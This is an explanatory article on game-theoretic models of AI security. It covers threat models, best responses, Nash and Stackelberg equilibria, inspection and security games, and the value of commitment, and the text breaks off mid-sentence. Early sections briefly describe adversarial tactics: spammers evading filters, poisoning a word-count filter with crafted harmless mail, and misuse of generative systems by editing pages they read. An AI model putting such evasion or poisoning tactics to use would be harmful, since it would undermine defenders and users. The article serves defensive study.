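# Game-theoretic models of AI systems and their attackers: interests, information and order of moves

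## What a game model of an attack contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Researchers apply it to the security of AI systems because some people gain when these systems fail, including spammers, thieves with stolen card numbers, and users who want a chatbot to write what its makers have tried to block. The defender builds or runs the AI system, and the attacker chooses inputs or data to make it fail or to profit from it. A game model specifies what each party wants, can do and knows, and whether either sees the other's choice before making its own. Researchers then use the model to work out what both will do.

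### Data that someone chose

Most machine learning does not allow for an attacker, because it assumes that the training data and the data the system meets in use come from the same probability distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption. It can be written as $P_T = P_E$, where $P_T$ is the distribution of the training data and $P_E$ is the distribution of the data met in use. A learning algorithm takes examples with known labels, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on them. Nobody has the future data at training time, so the error on these examples has to stand in for the error on new ones. Few errors on the old examples are a reason to expect few errors on new ones only if the stationarity assumption holds.

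Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give three cases in which new data differ from old because attackers take the defender's countermeasures into account. People who attack computer networks write their scripts with intrusion detection systems in mind. Card fraudsters adjust the amount per transaction and per day, and the type of business, to avoid setting off the card company's alerts. Spammers design message templates that get a low spam score from current filters.

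Data also change without an attack, and some learning methods can cope with such "concept drift". Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argue in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods are not enough against an attacker, because they allow the source of the data to change over time but not as a function of the classifier itself. If $f$ is the classifier in use, the distribution under drift is some $P_E$ that changes independently of $f$. Under attack it is $P_E(f)$, so retraining, which produces a new $f$, also produces a new $P_E$. For example, simple statistical spam filters did well at first, but spammers then began inserting innocent words and breaking up incriminating ones with punctuation. When the filters caught up, the spammers moved on to other tricks.

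An attacker can sometimes influence $P_T$ too. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless version before the campaign starts, it learns to let the pitch through.

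A made-up example shows how large the error can be. A bank blocks every card charge at or above a limit, which it can set at $500, $200 or $50. Each stolen card is good for one charge before the owner cancels it. The limits also block honest customers, which costs the bank $100 per stolen card at the $500 limit, $250 at the $200 limit and $600 at the $50 limit. Every fraudulent charge in last year's data was for $800, so all three limits would have stopped all the fraud, and the $500 limit looks best, with a predicted cost of $100 per stolen card. But a fraudster who finds out the limit will charge $499, and the bank's real cost will be $599.

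### From a threat model to a game

Security engineers usually deal with attackers by writing a threat model, which Barreno and colleagues define as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". The US standards agency NIST maintains a common vocabulary for threat models of AI systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack happens.

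The attacker's goals are to disrupt other people's use of the system (availability), to make it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), and to extract restricted information such as training data (privacy). For generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. The attacker's capabilities may include control over part of the training data, the labels on those data, the inputs at the time of use, the model's parameters or its source code. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers. With generative systems, an attacker may also be able to edit a web page or document that the model will later read. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system, through gray-box cases to black-box, where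 the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries.

In this vocabulary, the bank's fraudster has an integrity goal, controls the inputs, starts with black-box knowledge, and can send queries in the form of test charges. This profile is useful, but the bank can't use it alone to predict what the fraudster will charge, because the fraudster behaves differently when the limit is 500 dollars than when it is 50, and the profile is the same in both cases. A game also specifies what the attacker gains from each outcome, so the modeller can derive the attack for each defence under consideration.

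There is a halfway stage that much of the technical literature uses. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the attacker's problem against a fixed model as

$$\min_{\delta:\, c(\delta)\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y_T\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ the change the attacker makes to it, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y_T$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y_T$, and $c(\delta)\le\epsilon$ caps the cost of the change. The best $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, so a different model draws a different attack. The defender's problem then wraps around an attack of this kind:

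$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\delta:\, c(\delta)\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct output for training example $x_i$. In words, the defender looks for the parameters that leave the least error after the attacker has done its worst to every example. This is already a game, though a narrow one, in which the attacker wants nothing except the defender's error.

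The game still depends on the threat model, which supplies the cap and the cost function here. Barreno and colleagues describe how the threat model shapes a game more generally. The available moves and their order depend on whether the attacker can influence the training data. Which mistakes are harmful depends on whether the attacker is after integrity or availability. For a spam filter, the harmful mistake is letting spam through if the attacker is after integrity, and blocking legitimate mail if it is after availability. How widely the harm is spread depends on whether the attacker cares about one particular message or any message at all.

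A game model needs more inputs than a threat model, and the additional ones are the least reliable. Vorobeychik calls the usual cost functions highly stylized and finds that researchers choose between them more by the habits of their field than by analysis of real attackers. Dalvi and colleagues consider the assumption of optimal play highly unrealistic for spam, and add that standard theory gives no guidance on how to play against a suboptimal opponent. A threat model avoids both problems because the defender can assume the strongest attacker that fits the profile. Barreno and colleagues recommend leaning toward this assumption about capabilities. But a defender who prepares for everything an attacker could do may use a lot of resources to stop things no attacker would bother with.

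### Players, actions, payoffs, information, order

The first three parts of a game are a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) denotes them $(N, A, U)$.

A player can represent many people. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders of email, honest and abusive, as a single player facing the recipient. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, also cover models in which one defender faces several types of attacker at once. Most models in the literature, though, have only two players.

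The defender chooses an action $d$ from a set $D$, and the attacker chooses an action $a$ from a set $A$. From here on, $A$ refers only to the attacker's actions. For the bank, $D$ contains the three limits and $A$ contains the possible amounts to charge. For a learning system, $d$ may be a training procedure or a full set of model parameters, and $a$ may be a way of altering the data.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player: $u_D(d,a)$ for the defender and $u_A(d,a)$ for the attacker. When the limit is 500 and the charge is 499, $u_A = 499$ and $u_D = -599$. A cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, so minimising costs, as many machine learning papers do, is equivalent to maximising payoffs, as economists do.

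Information is what each player knows about the game itself. In the simplest models, both players know everything, including each other's payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues make this assumption and admit it is unlikely to hold in practice. When a player is unsure of the other's payoffs, abilities or knowledge, the game has incomplete information.

The order of moves also depends on what each player knows about the other's choice. In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if they act at different times. If the bank sets its limit on Monday and keeps it secret, and the fraudster strikes on Friday without having tested it, their moves count as simultaneous. In a sequential game, one player sees the other's choice before making its own. Zhou and colleagues give spam as an example, since the filter is in place from the day the email service opens and spammers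 can study it by sending messages for it to label.

The order of moves changes what counts as a strategy, which is a full plan for what a player does in every situation it can recognise. A fraudster who cannot see the limit recognises only one situation, so a strategy is a single amount, while a fraudster who can see it needs an amount for each limit, which is a function $r$ from $D$ to $A$. The attacker in the model of Barreno and colleagues has a strategy of this second kind, a procedure that takes the trained classifier as input and returns a distribution of data.

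These models all belong to non-cooperative game theory. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) used the term to mean that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication, not that the participants are hostile. In cooperative games, by contrast, players may form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. The *Award ceremony speech* for the economics prize that Nash shared with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten describes non-cooperative games as ones where the parties "cannot make binding agreements". A spammer and an email provider might both be better off with a truce that saved them the expense of constant upgrades, but no court would enforce it, so the model has to explain each side's behaviour by that side's own interest.

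### Best responses, mixing and opposed interests

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against a given strategy of the other. For the attacker facing a known $d$, the set of best responses is

$$BR_A(d) = \arg\max_{a\in A} u_A(d,a),$$

that is, every action that does at least as well as any alternative against $d$. Against a limit of 200 dollars the fraudster's best response is to charge 199. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used the word "counters" for the same relation.

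So far every strategy has been pure, meaning that it picks one action for certain. A mixed strategy picks actions at random with chosen probabilities. If $\sigma_D(d)$ is the probability that the defender plays $d$, and $\sigma_A(a)$ the probability that the attacker plays $a$, the attacker's payoff is the average

$$u_A(\sigma_D,\sigma_A)=\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{a\in A}\sigma_D(d)\,\sigma_A(a)\,u_A(d,a),$$

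which weights each outcome by how often it happens. Suppose the bank puts a limit of 500 on seven cards in ten and a limit of 50 on the rest, and the fraudster cannot tell which card is which. A charge of 499 now brings in 0.7 × 499, or about 349 dollars on average, and a charge of 49 brings in 49 for certain. Dasgupta and Collins describe defences that work on this principle, in which the defender switches at random among several classifiers instead of tuning a single one.

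How far the two sides' interests conflict is a separate matter. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss:

$$u_D(d,a)+u_A(d,a)=0 \quad\text{for all } d \text{ and } a.$$

The attacker's best response is then always the action that hurts the defender most, so planning for the worst case and planning for a rational attacker come to the same thing. If both sides have finitely many actions and may mix, a classical theorem adds that

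$$\max_{\sigma_D}\min_{\sigma_A}u_D(\sigma_D,\sigma_A)=\min_{\sigma_A}\max_{\sigma_D}u_D(\sigma_D,\sigma_A),$$

which means that the defender can guarantee itself the same average payoff whether it commits to its probabilities first or second.

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not cancel out. The bank's game is general-sum because the money it loses by blocking honest customers goes to nobody. Brückner and Scheffer give a stronger reason for the distinction. An email provider wants to catch most spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail, and a fraudster who wants to profit from phished account details is not pursuing the opposite of that goal. A provider that assumes otherwise will often be too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues report a similar problem in their own earlier experiments, where classifiers they had prepared for unlimited tampering lost accuracy when the real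 attacks were mild. Vorobeychik is less troubled by this, because maximising error, though only a stand-in for what attackers want, has been an effective one.

### Equilibrium

Each player's best response depends on the other's strategy, so one needs a rule for where the reasoning stops. Nash's rule is that it stops at a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The pair $(\sigma_D^*,\sigma_A^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

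$$u_D(\sigma_D^*,\sigma_A^*)\ge u_D(\sigma_D,\sigma_A^*)\quad\text{and}\quad u_A(\sigma_D^*,\sigma_A^*)\ge u_A(\sigma_D^*,\sigma_A)$$

for every alternative $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

If the bank's limit is secret, no pair of pure strategies passes this test. If the fraudster charges 499, the bank prefers the limit of 200. The fraudster then prefers to charge 199, and the bank would rather go back to 500 and stop annoying its customers, which leads the fraudster back to 499. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise over their pure strategies. He also showed that an equilibrium mixture uses only pure strategies that are best responses. A player who randomises in equilibrium is therefore indifferent among the actions in the mixture, and we can use this indifference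 to solve for the probabilities.

The theorem allows a game to have several equilibria. In one of Nash's examples, two players each have two actions, and both receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the first action, for both to choose the second, or for each to choose by tossing a fair coin. If one player chooses the first action, expecting the first equilibrium, and the other chooses the second action, expecting the second, both receive −10. This cannot happen in zero-sum games, because combining strategies from different equilibria leaves the payoffs the same. In general-sum games, a defender may compute an equilibrium correctly and still do badly because the attacker is playing a different one.

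When one player sees the other's choice, there is a more direct way to solve the game. The leader is the player who commits first, and the follower is the one who sees that commitment and responds. Backward induction starts from the last move. For each thing the leader might do, one finds the follower's best response; then one gives the leader the option whose consequences, with that response included, are best for the leader. With the bank as leader, in dollars per stolen card:

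| Limit | Fraudster's best response | Stolen | Cost of blocking honest customers | Bank's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | charge 499 | 499 | 100 | 599 |
| 200 | charge 199 | 199 | 250 | 449 |
| 50 | charge 49 | 49 | 600 | 649 |

The bank should set the limit at 200, although last year's data gave it no reason to. Working this out takes a minute when there are only three options. When the leader chooses a vector of model parameters, each candidate vector involves a separate optimisation problem. Brückner and Scheffer note that even the simplest, fully linear problems with this nested form are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them efficiently.

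The result of this procedure is a Stackelberg equilibrium: the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond optimally to it, together with that response. With the defender as leader, the commitment is

$$d^*\in\arg\max_{d\in D}\;\min_{a\in BR_A(d)} u_D(d,a),$$

so the defender picks the action that serves it best once the attacker has replied in the attacker's own interest. The inner minimum matters only when the attacker has several equally good replies. Brückner and Scheffer then assume the one that is worst for the defender, while other writers break ties in the leader's favour.

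Sequential games have Nash equilibria too, but some of them rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose an email provider can run a strict filter or a lenient one, and a spammer plans to send the usual volume under the lenient filter and a crippling flood under the strict one. The flood would cost the spammer more than it earned. If the provider believes the plan, its best response is the lenient filter. The flood then never happens, so planning it doesn't lower the spammer's payoff, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the provider did choose the strict filter, the spammer would do better not to send the flood.

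Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium in which each player would also act optimally in situations that are never reached. With the defender moving first and the attacker following a plan $r^*$, the conditions are

$$r^*(d)\in BR_A(d)\ \text{ for every } d\in D,\qquad d^*\in\arg\max_{d\in D}u_D\big(d,r^*(d)\big).$$

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker's plan must be optimal after every possible defence, and the defender must choose optimally given that plan. A Nash equilibrium requires the attacker's plan to be optimal only after $d^*$, the defence the defender actually adopts. Backward induction makes the plan optimal after every defence, which is why Brückner and Scheffer can describe the Stackelberg equilibrium as a special case of the subgame perfect equilibrium.

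### A short history

Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader and follower in 1934 in a German book on competition between firms, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In a comment on the book, the economist Eric Maskin credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. Nash's equilibrium followed in 1950. Reinhard Selten later refined it for interactions that unfold over time by removing unlikely equilibria, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's biographical page on him. Dalvi and colleagues brought the approach to machine learning in 2004 with a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Dasgupta and Collins write that both sides in that game play Nash strategies, but the 2004 paper computes one side's best reply and then the other's, and leaves the general question of equilibrium open. Brückner and Scheffer took up that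 question in 2009 for what they called prediction games, in which both players commit simultaneously. In 2011 they published the sequential version, with the defender as leader.

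## One small game solved under three orders of play

A provider runs an AI service and receives a request from a user who may want to attack it. The provider can inspect the request, which costs 2, or skip the inspection. The user can attack or refrain. An uninspected attack costs the provider 10 and gains the user 5. An inspected attack fails and costs the user 5, perhaps because the provider closes the account. A user who refrains gets 0. The provider is the defender and the user is the attacker. Each cell gives the provider's payoff first:

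| | Attack | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −2, −5 | −2, 0 |
| **Skip** | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |

Games like this are older than the study of attacks on machine learning. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications to disarmament, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution. The payoffs in the table stay fixed below, and only the order of play changes.

### Neither side sees the other's choice

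In the simultaneous game, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the provider inspects, the user refrains, but then the provider would rather skip and save the 2. If the provider skips, the user attacks, but then the provider would rather inspect. So both sides must mix, and each must be indifferent between its two actions.

Let $p$ be the probability that the provider inspects and $q$ the probability that the user attacks. Attacking earns the user $-5p+5(1-p)=5-10p$ on average, and refraining earns 0. These are equal at $p=1/2$. Inspecting earns the provider −2 whatever the user does, and skipping earns $-10q$ on average. These are equal at $q=1/5$. So the provider inspects half of requests, the user attacks in a fifth of them, and the average payoffs are −2 for the provider and 0 for the user.

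Over 1,000 requests, that makes 500 inspections, which cost 1,000, and 200 attacks. Half of the attacks get through and cost another 1,000.

Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the provider raises the penalty for a caught attack from 5 to 15. The user is now indifferent when $5(1-p)-15p=0$, so the inspection rate falls to 1/4. The attack rate stays at 1/5 and the provider still gets −2, because the provider's own payoffs haven't changed. With the penalty at 5, lowering the cost of an inspection to 1 would reduce the attack rate to 1/10 and leave the inspection rate at 1/2.

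The provider's equilibrium payoff of −2 is also unsatisfying, because the provider could guarantee itself the same payoff by inspecting every request, without knowing anything about the user. If it inspects only half and the user attacks more often than in equilibrium, it does worse, down to −6 if every request is an attack. Inspecting everything is therefore safer for a provider that doubts the user will attack at the equilibrium rate, but it isn't part of an equilibrium, because the user would then refrain from attacking and the provider would want to stop inspecting.

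### The provider commits to a visible rate

Now suppose the provider announces its inspection rate and cannot go back on it. The user sees the rate before choosing, but not which requests the provider will inspect. Below one half, the user attacks. Above one half, the user refrains. The provider's payoff is therefore

$$u_D(p)=\begin{cases}-2p-10(1-p)=-10+8p & \text{if } p<1/2,\\[2pt] -2p & \text{if } p>1/2.\end{cases}$$

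The provider's payoff climbs towards −6 as the inspection rate approaches one half from below, jumps to almost −1 just past it, and then declines as the provider makes more inspections than it needs. The provider gets −1.02 at a rate of 0.51 and −1.002 at 0.501. Over 1,000 requests, it makes about 500 inspections and faces no attacks, so its loss is roughly half what it is in the simultaneous game. The user gets 0 in both games.

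At an inspection rate of exactly one half, the user is indifferent, so the modeller has to specify what the user does. The provider gets −1 if the user refrains and −6 if the user attacks. Under the pessimistic rule that Brückner and Scheffer use, the provider has no best rate, because any rate above one half can be improved by moving closer to one half, but at one half itself the user attacks. Most of the literature on security games avoids this problem by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and calls the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that the assumption serves to make the optimum well defined, since the leader can usually get almost the same payoff by adjusting its strategy slightly. In this game, the provider could inspect 50.1 per cent of requests instead of 50.

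With ties broken this way, the provider's strategy is the same in both versions of the game, but the predicted attack rate is one fifth in the simultaneous version and zero in the sequential one. The provider can therefore use either model to decide how often to inspect, but to forecast attacks it has to know which one applies. The attack success rate would not help much, because half of all attempts succeed in the simultaneous version and there are no attempts to count in the sequential one.

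The attacks disappear because of the commitment. In the simultaneous game, the user has to attack one time in five or the provider would stop inspecting. A committed provider keeps inspecting, even though it could save its remaining costs by skipping every inspection once the user has decided not to attack. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) therefore requires the commitment to be absolute. A statement of intent does not work if the leader would profit from breaking it, because the follower will expect the leader to do so.

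The commitment must also be to a rate, with the individual draws hidden. If the user can see which requests the provider will inspect, the user attacks all the others, and the provider gets $-10+8p$ at every rate. Its best choice is then to inspect everything, for a payoff of −2. Conitzer makes the general point that committing to a mixed strategy is different from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the outcome of the draw, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. (A user may also see the rate itself only imperfectly, a complication for the discussion of who moves first.)

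Von Stengel finds the same pattern when the inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over several periods. Suppose there are two periods, one inspection, and an inspectee who plans one violation, with a penalty for being caught equal to the reward for getting away with it. Under Von Stengel's formula, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspectee then expects to gain 1/3 of the reward whether it violates at once or waits. Violating at once succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, while waiting brings the reward only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which has probability 1/3. When both choose simultaneously, the inspectee randomizes between violating and acting legally. When the inspector commits to the same schedule, the inspectee acts legally as long as an inspection remains. Commitment therefore leaves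 the inspector better off if a caught violation is worse for the inspector than legal behaviour. The idea dates from Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call it inspector leadership in their survey *Inspection games* (2002).

### The user moves first

In the third version, the provider sees what the user has done before deciding whether to inspect. "Inspecting" now means spending 2 to stop an attack that the provider already knows about. If the user attacks, the provider inspects, because it gets −2 by inspecting and −10 by skipping, and the user gets −5. If the user refrains, the provider skips the inspection. The user therefore refrains, and both sides get 0.

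| Order of play | Inspection rate | Attack rate | Provider's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1/2 | 1/5 | −2 | 0 |
| Provider commits to a visible rate | just above 1/2 | 0 | about −1 | 0 |
| User moves first, in plain view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The provider does best when it moves last, because it can then inspect only when there is an attack. But this requires the provider to see the attack itself. Suppose instead that the user could commit to an attack rate, and the provider saw the rate but not the individual attacks. If the rate is below one fifth, the provider's best response is to skip inspection, so the user would attack just under one request in five and never be inspected. The user would then earn about 1 per request, and the provider would be back at about −2. Attackers rarely publish binding attack rates, so this case matters mostly because the phrase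 "the attacker moves first" can describe either situation.

### Two entry points and the minimax theorem

In the inspection game, the provider's loss is not the user's gain, and both would be content with no attacks and no inspections. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the order of play has a different effect. Suppose a provider can guard only one of two entry points, A and B. If the attacker picks the unguarded one, the provider loses 10 and the attacker gains 10. If the attacker picks the guarded one, nothing happens. The provider's payoffs are:

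| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0 | −10 |
| **Guard B** | −10 | 0 |

When the first mover does not randomise, the provider does 10 better by moving second. If the provider moves first, the attacker goes to the unguarded entry point and the provider gets −10. If the attacker moves first, the provider guards the entry point the attacker chose and gets 0.

Now suppose both sides randomise, and the second mover sees only the first mover's probabilities. If the provider guards A with probability $x$, it loses an average of $10(1-x)$ from an attack on A and $10x$ from an attack on B. The larger of these losses is smallest at $x=1/2$, where both are 5. If the attacker chooses each entry point half the time, the provider loses 5 on average whichever one it guards. The provider's average payoff is therefore −5 whether it moves first, second or at the same time as the attacker.

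In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that going first does not lower the defender's average payoff in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, provided both sides can use mixed strategies. The average payoff $v$ that the defender can then guarantee itself, here −5, is the value of the game. Conitzer gives an intuitive reason to expect this payoff when sophisticated players meet repeatedly. A defender who averaged less than $v$ could switch to the strategy that guarantees $v$, and an attacker who let the defender average more than $v$ could switch to the strategy that holds the defender to $v$.

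The theorem requires exactly opposed payoffs and mixed strategies whose draws stay hidden from the other side. The inspection game's payoffs aren't exactly opposed, which is why the order of play still affected the provider's payoff when the provider could randomise. With pure strategies, the only general result is that the defender does no better by moving first than by moving second. In the example, the defender gets −10 by moving first and 0 by moving second.

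Of the theorem's conditions, finitely many actions is the one that machine learning problems most often violate. A defender who chooses model parameters has infinitely many options, and so may an attacker who alters an image. A standard extension of the theorem covers such cases if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximizing player's choice and convex in the minimizing player's choice.

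In one small game, two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. The maximiser wants the squared distance between the numbers to be large, and the minimiser wants it to be small. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser copies the number and the distance is 0. If the minimiser goes first, its best choice is 1/2, and the maximiser then picks 0 or 1, for a squared distance of 1/4. Randomising removes this difference, because a maximiser who goes first can toss a coin between 0 and 1 and average at least 1/4 against any number the minimiser picks before seeing the result. In some games with infinitely many strategies, the difference remains even when players randomise. The error of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so a defender who trains one against worst-case inputs cannot assume that the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference.

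### What commitment is worth

Announcing a pure strategy can leave a provider worse off than not announcing one. In the two-entry-point game, it lowers the provider's payoff from −5 to −10. Similarly, a player who announces "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors lets the opponent win by playing paper.

Commitment is safer when the leader can use mixed strategies. The main theorem of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) implies that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The argument is short if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The leader can commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. Every action in the follower's equilibrium mixture is a best response to that strategy, and the follower picks the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff. The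 leader therefore gets at least its average payoff over the mixture, which is its equilibrium payoff.

In the inspection game, when the provider inspects half the time, it gets −6 if the attacker attacks and −1 if the attacker refrains. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the attacker attacks one fifth of the time, so the provider's expected payoff is −2. With commitment, the attacker always refrains and the provider gets −1.

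Without the assumption about ties, the comparison is between sets of payoffs. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single number for most games, and that this interval is at least as good as the set of the leader's Nash payoffs. This result is for two players, and von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more, so a provider facing several independent attackers can't simply rely on it.

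Commitment can also change what the leader does. Conitzer illustrates this with a game in which the leader picks a row and the follower a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so in the simultaneous game the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play Up and Down with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent, and if it chooses Right the leader averages 2.5. This strategy uses Down, which the leader would never play in the simultaneous game, so a defender who mistook one situation for the other would choose the wrong strategy here as well as make the wrong forecast.

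In this example, committing to a pure strategy gains 1, and committing to a mixture gains another 0.5. In the inspection game, the whole gain comes from the mixture, because the best pure commitment is to inspect everything, which yields −2 and adds no gain. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) study the size of such gains in extreme cases and on average in randomly generated games.

### Computing the best commitment

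One could search for the best mixed commitment by trying many candidates, but the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of actions. With ten actions and probabilities in steps of one per cent, there are about four trillion mixtures, and the best of them may still miss the optimum.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. It goes through the attacker's actions one at a time. For each action $a^*$, it asks for the best the defender can do with a mixed strategy that makes $a^*$ a best response:

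$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\sigma_D}\quad & \sum_{d\in D}\sigma_D(d)\,u_D(d,a^*)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{d\in D}\sigma_D(d)\,\big[u_A(d,a^*)-u_A(d,a)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } a\in A,\\ & \sum_{d\in D}\sigma_D(d)=1,\qquad \sigma_D(d)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint ensures that the attacker has no better option than $a^*$. The objective and constraints are linear in the defender's probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The defender solves one program for each of the attacker's actions and keeps the best solution. A program has no solution if no defender strategy makes that action a best option for the attacker.

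The inspection game has two programs, one for each attacker action. Refraining is a best response when $p\ge 1/2$, and the provider's payoff $-2p$ is then at most −1. Attacking is a best response when $p\le 1/2$, and the provider's payoff $-10+8p$ is then at most −6. The provider prefers −1, so it inspects half of all requests.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder in general. A single linear program can find one in a zero-sum game, but Conitzer reports that no known algorithm is always efficient for general two-player games, and complexity results suggest that none exists. A leader's problem is therefore easier to solve than the simultaneous one, at least when both sides have a manageable number of actions.

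The list is often unmanageable. A defender who assigns many guards to many targets has exponentially many possible assignments, and a defender who chooses model parameters, as in Brückner and Scheffer's NP-hard problems, has no finite list at all. The problem is also hard when the defender doesn't know which of several kinds of attacker it faces, and repeated play adds more difficulty. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a defender who keeps shifting protection among several targets over time. They still take the strong Stackelberg equilibrium as the standard to match, but consider it too hard to compute when there are many targets. They propose a family of strategies that takes less computation and can reach the same payoff under certain conditions.

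### When the defender need not know the order

A defender often can't tell whether the attacker has observed its strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues call this the defender's dilemma and solve it for a class of security games. In a security game, the attacker picks one target and the defender spreads limited resources over the targets. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether the defender has covered it. Covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two-entry-point game is a very small example. Larger security games underlie the software that Los Angeles airport used to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and a similar system for assigning US air marshals to flights.

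A resource may cover several targets, as when a marshal flies out on one plane and back on another. Korzhyk and colleagues call such a set of targets a schedule. They show that if a resource able to cover a schedule can also cover any part of it, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore play a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

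The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Now suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could take one of the minimising strategies and remove a little coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the original strategy, just enough for them to remain its favourites. Those targets would still have more coverage than before, so the defender would do better whichever one the attacker chose, and the original strategy can't have been optimal. The proof needs the condition on schedules so that the defender can remove coverage from selected targets.

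Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, so a defender's strategy from one equilibrium and an attacker's strategy from another together still form an equilibrium. Security games therefore avoid the risk in Nash's matching example, where two players who had different equilibria in mind could each lose 10.

Without the condition on schedules, the two solutions can differ widely. In one of their counterexamples, a single resource covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 10 if it is covered and 9 if it is not. For target 2, the payoffs are −2 and −3. The attacker has little interest in targets 3 and 4. As leader, the defender covers the first pair half the time. This keeps target 1 attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5 on average.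 In the simultaneous game, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be rare. When Korzhyk and colleagues ran experiments on games that did not meet the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was almost always also a Nash strategy. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as an attacker on an online service often can.

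The inspection game is outside this class, because inspecting a harmless request lowers the provider's payoff by 2, while in a security game covering a target does not in itself lower the defender's payoff. The two inspection rates agree in the inspection game for a simpler reason. In both versions, the provider's rate makes the user indifferent, so it depends only on the user's payoffs.

The attack rate of one fifth, by contrast, comes from the provider's payoffs, so to attack at that rate a user must know how much the provider loses from an inspection and from a successful attack. Korzhyk and colleagues consider assuming such knowledge much harder to justify in practice than the sequential model's assumption that the attacker observes the defender's strategy and responds to it. In both models, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs.

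## Writing down each player's actions, gains and costs

The payoffs in the inspection game were round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A provider with a real system has to work out its own losses and estimate the attacker's gains. The gains are usually harder to work out because attackers don't disclose them.

### What goes into the payoffs

A defender loses something when it misses an attack and when it blocks legitimate use, and the two losses are rarely the same size. For an email provider, Brückner and Scheffer write, missed spam adds to processing and storage costs, while losing a legitimate message can be critical for business. The ratio between these losses determines how sure a filter should be before it blocks anything. Let a correct decision be worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message $-L$. If a message is spam with probability $p$, blocking it yields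 $p-L(1-p)$ on average and delivering it yields $(1-p)-p$. Blocking is better when

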